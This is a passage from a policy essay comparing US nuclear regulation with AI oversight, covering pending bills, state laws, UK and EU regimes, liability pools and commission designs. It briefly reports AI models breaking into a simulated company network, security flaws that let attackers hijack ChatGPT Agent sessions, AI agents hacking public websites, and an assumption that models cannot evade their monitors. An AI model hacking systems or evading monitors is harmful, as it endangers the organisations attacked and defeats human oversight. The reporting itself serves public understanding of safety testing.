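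A developer that released a model without taking part in the tests would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But developers would not have to pass the tests, so DOE could conclude that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop its release. The sponsors present the program as a way to gather evidence first. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

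The threshold may not stay useful that long. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall below it. DOE could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

DOE is a practical host for the AI risk program described in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, because its laboratories have powerful computers, weapons experts and places to do classified work. But DOE also promotes AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, which was created by an order that describes a "race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*). It also offers land for AI data centers. The bill would give DOE a conflict of interest like the AEC's, though DOE would have less to decide because it would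 write reports rather than issue licenses.

Other proposals would go further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Of these proposals, the draft comes closest to giving the government a power like the NRC's to refuse a license. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

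### State laws and attempts to override them

Several states acted before Congress did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

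Neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. California holds developers to plans they write themselves, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can violate. Developers can also change a plan if they publish the new version with their reasons.

The federal government has tried to weaken or override such laws. A 2025 budget bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's remains in force unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

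Congress may yet do so as part of a trade. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override them for three years. One safety group said the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Companies would gain a single set of rules, but any benefit to the public would depend on what the federal government could refuse and whether it had enough experts to recognize a dangerous model.

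### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded than CAISI and has more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the science ministry, has no legal independence and can't stop a model's release. Like CAISI, it tests models before release only if developers agree. In February 2025, the British government also dropped "safety" from the institute's name.

The UK AI Security Institute still publishes findings that a developer might not welcome. On December 1, 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute concluded that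 the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had already released both models, so the report informed the public but could not affect the decision to release them.

The European Union has the strongest law. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the model withdrawn.

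Europe has faced the demand for speed too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI in products such as medical devices would have until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and it included the delay in a package meant to make European business more competitive. The proposal didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and it would give the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models.

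### What the companies promise

With so few legal limits, much of AI oversight consists of companies' promises. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

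The argument has some merit, because a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't stop its competitors. But every developer can say the same about its own competitors, and a promise that lapses when competitors move ahead is least likely to hold when competition is most intense. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A law that applied to every company would remove Anthropic's objection, at least within the country that passed it.

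On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision. According to a November report in The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show how far the concern has spread, but they do not show whether Anthropic's models are less safe than its competitors'.

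At the White House on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the industry's latest set of promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

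Independent audits would be an improvement if the auditors could publish what they found and the companies couldn't easily replace them. The accord suggests that Congress might eventually write these steps into law.

### Releases that changed

There are few public examples of an overseer changing an AI product, and the clearest American one came after release. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how the American center, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The company had invited both bodies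 to test its systems and was free to ignore their findings.

Italy's data protection authority has done more. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The case shows that a large developer will make changes quickly to return to a market, but because the order concerned privacy, it doesn't prove that the regulator could have judged whether a model was dangerous.

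Companies have also chosen to hold back models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, though no law required it to do so.

The NSA's tests could produce more cases, but the public might never hear of them. A company could keep a bad classified result secret whether it delayed the model's release because of it or released the model anyway.

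### The race with China in both debates

Trump has used the race with China to argue for fewer limits on AI as well as for faster reactors. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he argued that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win. In a September 14, 2026 post linked by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and claimed that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". He also complained in the post that Google was planning a plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

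In its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI plan, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked for both relief from state AI laws and faster construction of energy infrastructure.

The claim about China is wrong. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Chinese developers therefore face a government check that American ones don't. Much of that review concerns political content, though, so it isn't a model for safety testing.

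The argument is also easier to test for AI models than for reactors. Licensing is only one of many causes of delay for a reactor, while 30 days of testing before release can delay a model by at most 30 days. Anyone who opposes such tests because of China would have to show that a month matters, or that the tests would become much slower. National rivalry can also be a reason for testing. EO 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation", yet it created the NSA's tests because models that can hack are a danger to national security.

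### Where oversight has tightened

Some AI oversight has expanded despite this pressure. The NSA's tests and the FTC's subpoenas are new in 2026, and both came from an administration that opposes strict regulation. Trump signed the accord with AI companies and announced the task force within three weeks of calling the danger a hoax. In between, he was still praising the companies for policing themselves.

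Incidents seem to have caused much of the change. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders about AI agents that had hacked into public websites, and concluded that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Other members revived a bill to require an off switch that a human can activate. Solender points out that the parties tend to cooperate after a crisis. Congress and the NRC also tightened nuclear safety after crises.

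Congress didn't pass a law in response to the crisis before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signaled that the House would not act before its recess. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus.

Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, and many of the new members want stricter AI rules. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute thinks Trump's veto power will push them toward lighter ones (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a mandatory testing law would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

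## How far the nuclear case carries over to AI

People have drawn conflicting lessons for AI from the history of nuclear regulation. One is a warning that if an expert regulator with a strong statute and the memory of past accidents gives way to a demand for speed, newer and weaker AI bodies will give way sooner. Much of the nuclear evidence comes from Guerra and Khlaaf, who argue that AI companies' claims of urgency have put "unprecedented pressure" on regulators. Some people worried about AI draw a different lesson, that its oversight should be more like nuclear oversight. A former safety lead at OpenAI thinks releases of the most advanced models should involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Sunstein cites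 the NRC as a precedent for a new AI agency.

Some draw the opposite lesson, that caution stifled a useful technology and AI should have no equivalent of the NRC. In a 2023 manifesto that also opposed slowing down AI, Marc Andreessen blamed precautionary thinking for holding back nuclear power. But the same history has led others to want a regulator. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues that central federal oversight, which began with the AEC, helped American companies lead the world in nuclear technology, and recommends clear federal rules for AI.

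Other critics think the two cases differ too much to teach either lesson. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists their main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is software that is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks.

### The warning as an argument

The warning rests on four premises:

1. The NRC has strong legal powers, an expert staff and long experience, including experience of accidents.
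2. Under pressure for speed, the NRC has given way on safety.
3. AI oversight bodies face similar pressure and have fewer of these strengths.
4. The stronger a regulator is, the longer it can resist pressure.

Therefore, AI oversight bodies will give way sooner than the NRC did.

There is good evidence that the NRC is stronger than the bodies overseeing AI, and that those bodies face similar pressure. The claim that the NRC has given way on safety is only partly true. It has proposed dropping ALARA and loosening other rules, but it kept the main dose limits, and nobody has shown that it approved an inadequate application.

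The weakest premise is that regulators with more legal power resist pressure for longer. The power to refuse a license also gives companies more reason to try to control the regulator. A reactor company cannot sell electricity without the NRC's approval, whereas an AI developer gains little by weakening a testing center that cannot stop a release. In 2026 the Trump administration was loosening reactor rules while it set up new tests for AI models and subpoenaed AI companies. How recently each technology has proved dangerous may explain this difference better than the regulators' legal power. The last American meltdown was in 1979, while AI systems broke into other companies' computers only months ago.

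Some AI overseers have still given way. The European Union's delay to its rules for high-risk AI became law in July 2026, six days before those rules were due to take effect, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The nuclear case therefore supports the narrower warning that giving an AI agency the power to refuse approval would not by itself protect it from a president who wanted it to approve.

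### Six features compared

| Feature | Nuclear power | AI | Lesson it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The NRC must license a commercial reactor | No general requirement in the United States | The warning |
| Measuring risk | Estimated accident rates, with large uncertainties | Tests of abilities, but no accepted accident rate | The cases differ |
| Pace of design | Years or decades | Months | The cases differ |
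| Number of actors | 94 reactors with known owners | A few leading developers, many users, and models anyone can download | The cases differ |
| Visibility of accidents | Meltdowns are obvious, but early signs can stay hidden | Harm can be hard to detect or trace | The warning |
| Who pays for harm | Insurance and an industry pool, set by law | Mostly lawsuits, while insurers withdraw | The warning |

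AI overseers lack the NRC's main power because AI has no licensing requirement. The government can still block a model in other ways. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Congress did not write export law to judge whether a model is safe for the public, and a president can lift such a restriction as easily as impose it.

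The history of nuclear regulation is a poor guide to how much licensing would burden AI developers. Regulation hurt reactor projects mostly by changing requirements during construction, which takes years. An AI developer could often meet a new requirement in its next model, a few months later. But an 18-month review would delay a model's release until it was obsolete. The argument against an AI regulator is therefore persuasive if the regulator would copy the NRC's timetable, but much less so if its reviews would take 30 days.

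Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model, and its behavior can change with a user's wording or an attacker's skill. Tests can show that a model can break into a network, but not how often someone will use it to do so. This makes it hard to set a threshold for AI like the NRC's goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor a year, but it does not rule out licensing. For years, the AEC licensed reactors without good estimates of accident rates, relying instead on backup systems and safety margins.

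The pace of AI would cause more trouble for a regulator's rules than for its powers. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route, took about six years to write. An AI agency that put each test into a regulation would always lag behind the technology. Congress could instead have the agency put only the required result in the regulation, such as protection against model theft, and update its tests without a full rulemaking.

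The small number of leading developers makes AI oversight easier, but copying makes it harder. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied over the internet, and anyone can keep running it after its developer has published the weights. Several researchers in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced chips instead, much as governments control uranium. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controls on chips cannot recall weights that are already public.

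Regulators may also learn less from AI accidents because fewer people will recognize them. An AI's wrong diagnosis can look like a doctor's mistake, and a hacked company may never learn which model the attacker used. The nuclear industry has had a milder form of this problem. At Three Mile Island, operators repeated a mistake others had made 18 months earlier, because nobody had passed on the warning. CSIS reports that Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A national reporting system would need to include near misses, as aviation's does.

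These differences are a strong reason not to copy the NRC's technical rules, but they matter much less for lessons about how an agency behaves. Staff departures, conflicts of interest and dismissals do not depend on whether the agency oversees reactors or software.

### The 2025 review of nuclear analogies

Hatz reached a similar conclusion from a much wider range of comparisons, in a review of English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web, then followed up the reference lists. The review excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The 43 remaining works dealt with the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and national safety regulation.

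Hatz found that authors used the analogy in several ways that did not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence. Others used nuclear history to make ambitious ideas respectable, or to identify approaches that would fail. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. One of the works concludes that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead.

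The works on domestic safety regulation are most directly relevant to the NRC. Hatz describes them as "quite optimistic". They examine the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints, and several recommend a single outside overseer with a clear mandate.

There are three reasons to discount that optimism. The review included only works that drew on nuclear history, so people who think the analogy is useless were less likely to appear. Hatz finished it in August 2025, before the NRC had proposed most of its new rules and the Supreme Court ended protection from dismissal. Hatz also classified how authors used the analogy but did not test whether their recommendations would work.

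### Liability under the Price-Anderson Act

Some nuclear safeguards depend less on the president than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. One is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which settles in advance who pays for a reactor accident. Each site's owner must buy $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

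The arrangement has outlasted many changes of government, and Congress has extended it through 2065. It also gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

The effect of nuclear liability insurance on safety is harder to establish. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor sells more than $300 million of electricity a year, so even doubling the premium would hardly affect its owner. No accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The second layer, a pool funded by the industry, has therefore never been used. Each reactor owes the pool at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If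 damages exceeded both layers, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation, and the law specifies no source for the money.

CSIS proposes a similar structure for AI, drawing on a report by insurers and researchers. Private insurance or the developer's own money would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. But insurers are currently moving away from covering AI damage, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of their requests to exclude it from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, less than the proposed first layer.

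A liability pool works best when many companies can pay for one company's accident. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion. That liability would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but a disaster that frightened customers away from AI could leave all five short of money at once. A single flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of businesses on the same day.

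Lawyers would also have to agree on what the pool covered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". CSIS recommends that Congress define the term in advance and start collecting incident data before it sets the size of a federal guarantee, because the right size depends on the likely losses. The lack of loss data is a good reason for caution about the amounts but a weaker reason to delay the whole system, since Congress passed Price-Anderson when commercial reactors had almost no record of losses.

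Liability can also work without a government guarantee. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims could sue even if regulators had done nothing, so a president would find it hard to disable this safeguard. But they could collect only what the company and its insurers had. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds to cover losses beyond that amount. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they would have reason to demand higher returns from a careless developer.

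### Peer inspection, expert advice and safety cases

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after Three Mile Island, also does not answer to the president. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from nuclear companies (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). NRC Chairman Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

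INPO's weakness is that membership is voluntary. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in DOE's pilot program belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, and Oklo hoped to join within the year. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to cut NRC inspections. That is reasonable for companies that INPO has inspected for decades, but the industry's culture offers no assurance about start-ups that have never run a reactor or joined INPO.

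In October, Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that one AI company's mistake could hurt them all, as in the nuclear industry, and that they could learn from that industry's self-regulation. The comparison holds for public trust, but AI companies' commercial interests differ from those of the utilities. Most utilities served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they could share lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also had little success at the Peach Bottom plant until the NRC ordered a shutdown. An AI equivalent of INPO would need insurers, large customers or the government to penalize companies that refused inspection.

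Expert committees can survive a hostile president if Congress has written them into law, as it did with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. An AI committee would need the same basis in law, access to unpublished test results and a duty to publish as much of its advice as security allowed. It could not stop the release of a model, but the public could see when officials ignored its published objections.

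Safety cases are useful because the company has to argue that its product is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. Hatz describes a proposal by Akash Wasil and colleagues under which AI developers would have to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Developers cannot yet calculate many of those risks, but they could state their assumptions, such as that a model cannot evade its monitors, and let others test them. A published safety case offers more protection than a secret one because outside experts can find its mistakes even if the regulator is unwilling to look for them.

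Countries also review one another's nuclear safety. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments submit reports for other governments to question. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to countries that invite them. Neither process can force a country to make changes. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007, and the regulator was still part of the economy ministry when the Fukushima disaster happened four years later.

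Many researchers in Hatz's review doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor software the way inspectors monitor uranium. Peer review would be much less demanding, because a visiting team would not have to search for secret models. The team could examine how a national institute tests models and whether the institute publishes unwelcome results. Allies could start soon, but Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear cooperation, which Hatz summarizes, found that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology. Cooperation between the United States and China would therefore be harder.

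### What an American AI commission could still look like

*Trump v. Slaughter* almost certainly rules out an AI commission that has the NRC's powers and whose members the president cannot fire at will. The U.S. Supreme Court would very probably treat licensing AI models as executive power, since it applies a law to private companies.

Sunstein would still create a five-member commission, because several members deliberate better than one administrator. The commission would write rules, investigate companies, fine them and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license models, and whether it should charge AI companies to fund its budget. He thinks it should ideally be independent, but that Congress probably cannot guarantee that independence. A president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, although no court would enforce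 the promise.

Presidential control has some advantages. Independent agencies' rules tended to have weaker supporting analysis because the agencies mostly escaped White House review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026). White House review could catch an AI rule whose costs far exceeded its benefits. But it could also let the White House weaken a good rule in private, unless Congress required the agency to publish its original draft.

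Congress can still make a commission harder to capture by requiring supermajority votes, although the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Congress could reduce that risk for an AI commission by requiring four of five votes to approve a dangerous model or loosen a rule, but only three to issue an emergency order. A president could still fire members over their votes, but the Senate would have to confirm their replacements.

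An independent body that only investigates and informs Congress may also be legal. The Court distinguished such work from enforcement and left the limits of executive power for later cases. The National Law Review describes the room left for independent bodies as narrow, and notes that the dissent considered even the Chemical Safety Board at risk, though it investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone. An AI investigation board could publish findings that a president disliked. If it could also punish companies that refused to cooperate, it would probably lose its claim to independence.

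Another design divides the work between government and private testers. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes that licensed private organizations measure what AI systems can do and that elected officials decide how to respond. Connecticut plans to license up to five such organizations in a voluntary trial starting in July 2027. A bipartisan House draft bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organization and undergo a review every six months. Under the bill, the federal testing center would license the organizations and receive $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

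The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the examiners would need a public license and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they examine. Freedman's organization, Fathom, developed the idea and paid for the CSIS report, so neither Fathom nor CSIS is neutral. The proposed rules would help, but an examiner would still need to please its customers to stay in business. The government could reduce the incentive to please developers by assigning examiners to them and collecting the fees itself.

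Private measurement would not make the government act on the results, so Congress would need to attach consequences to them. The federal testing center answers to the commerce secretary, who could ignore a bad finding or pressure the private organizations through their licenses. Congress could forbid the release of a model that failed a specified test, or require the agency to find "reasonable assurance" of safety first, as the NRC must for reactors. Jud Mathews argues in The Regulatory Review that such duties should be the NRC's "backbone" because courts can enforce them whatever the president wants, although judges may miss technical errors.

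States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. A state could create an AI commission whose members the governor could not fire at will, if its own constitution allowed it. But Congress could override the state's AI rules. For three years, the House draft would override state laws on how companies develop models.
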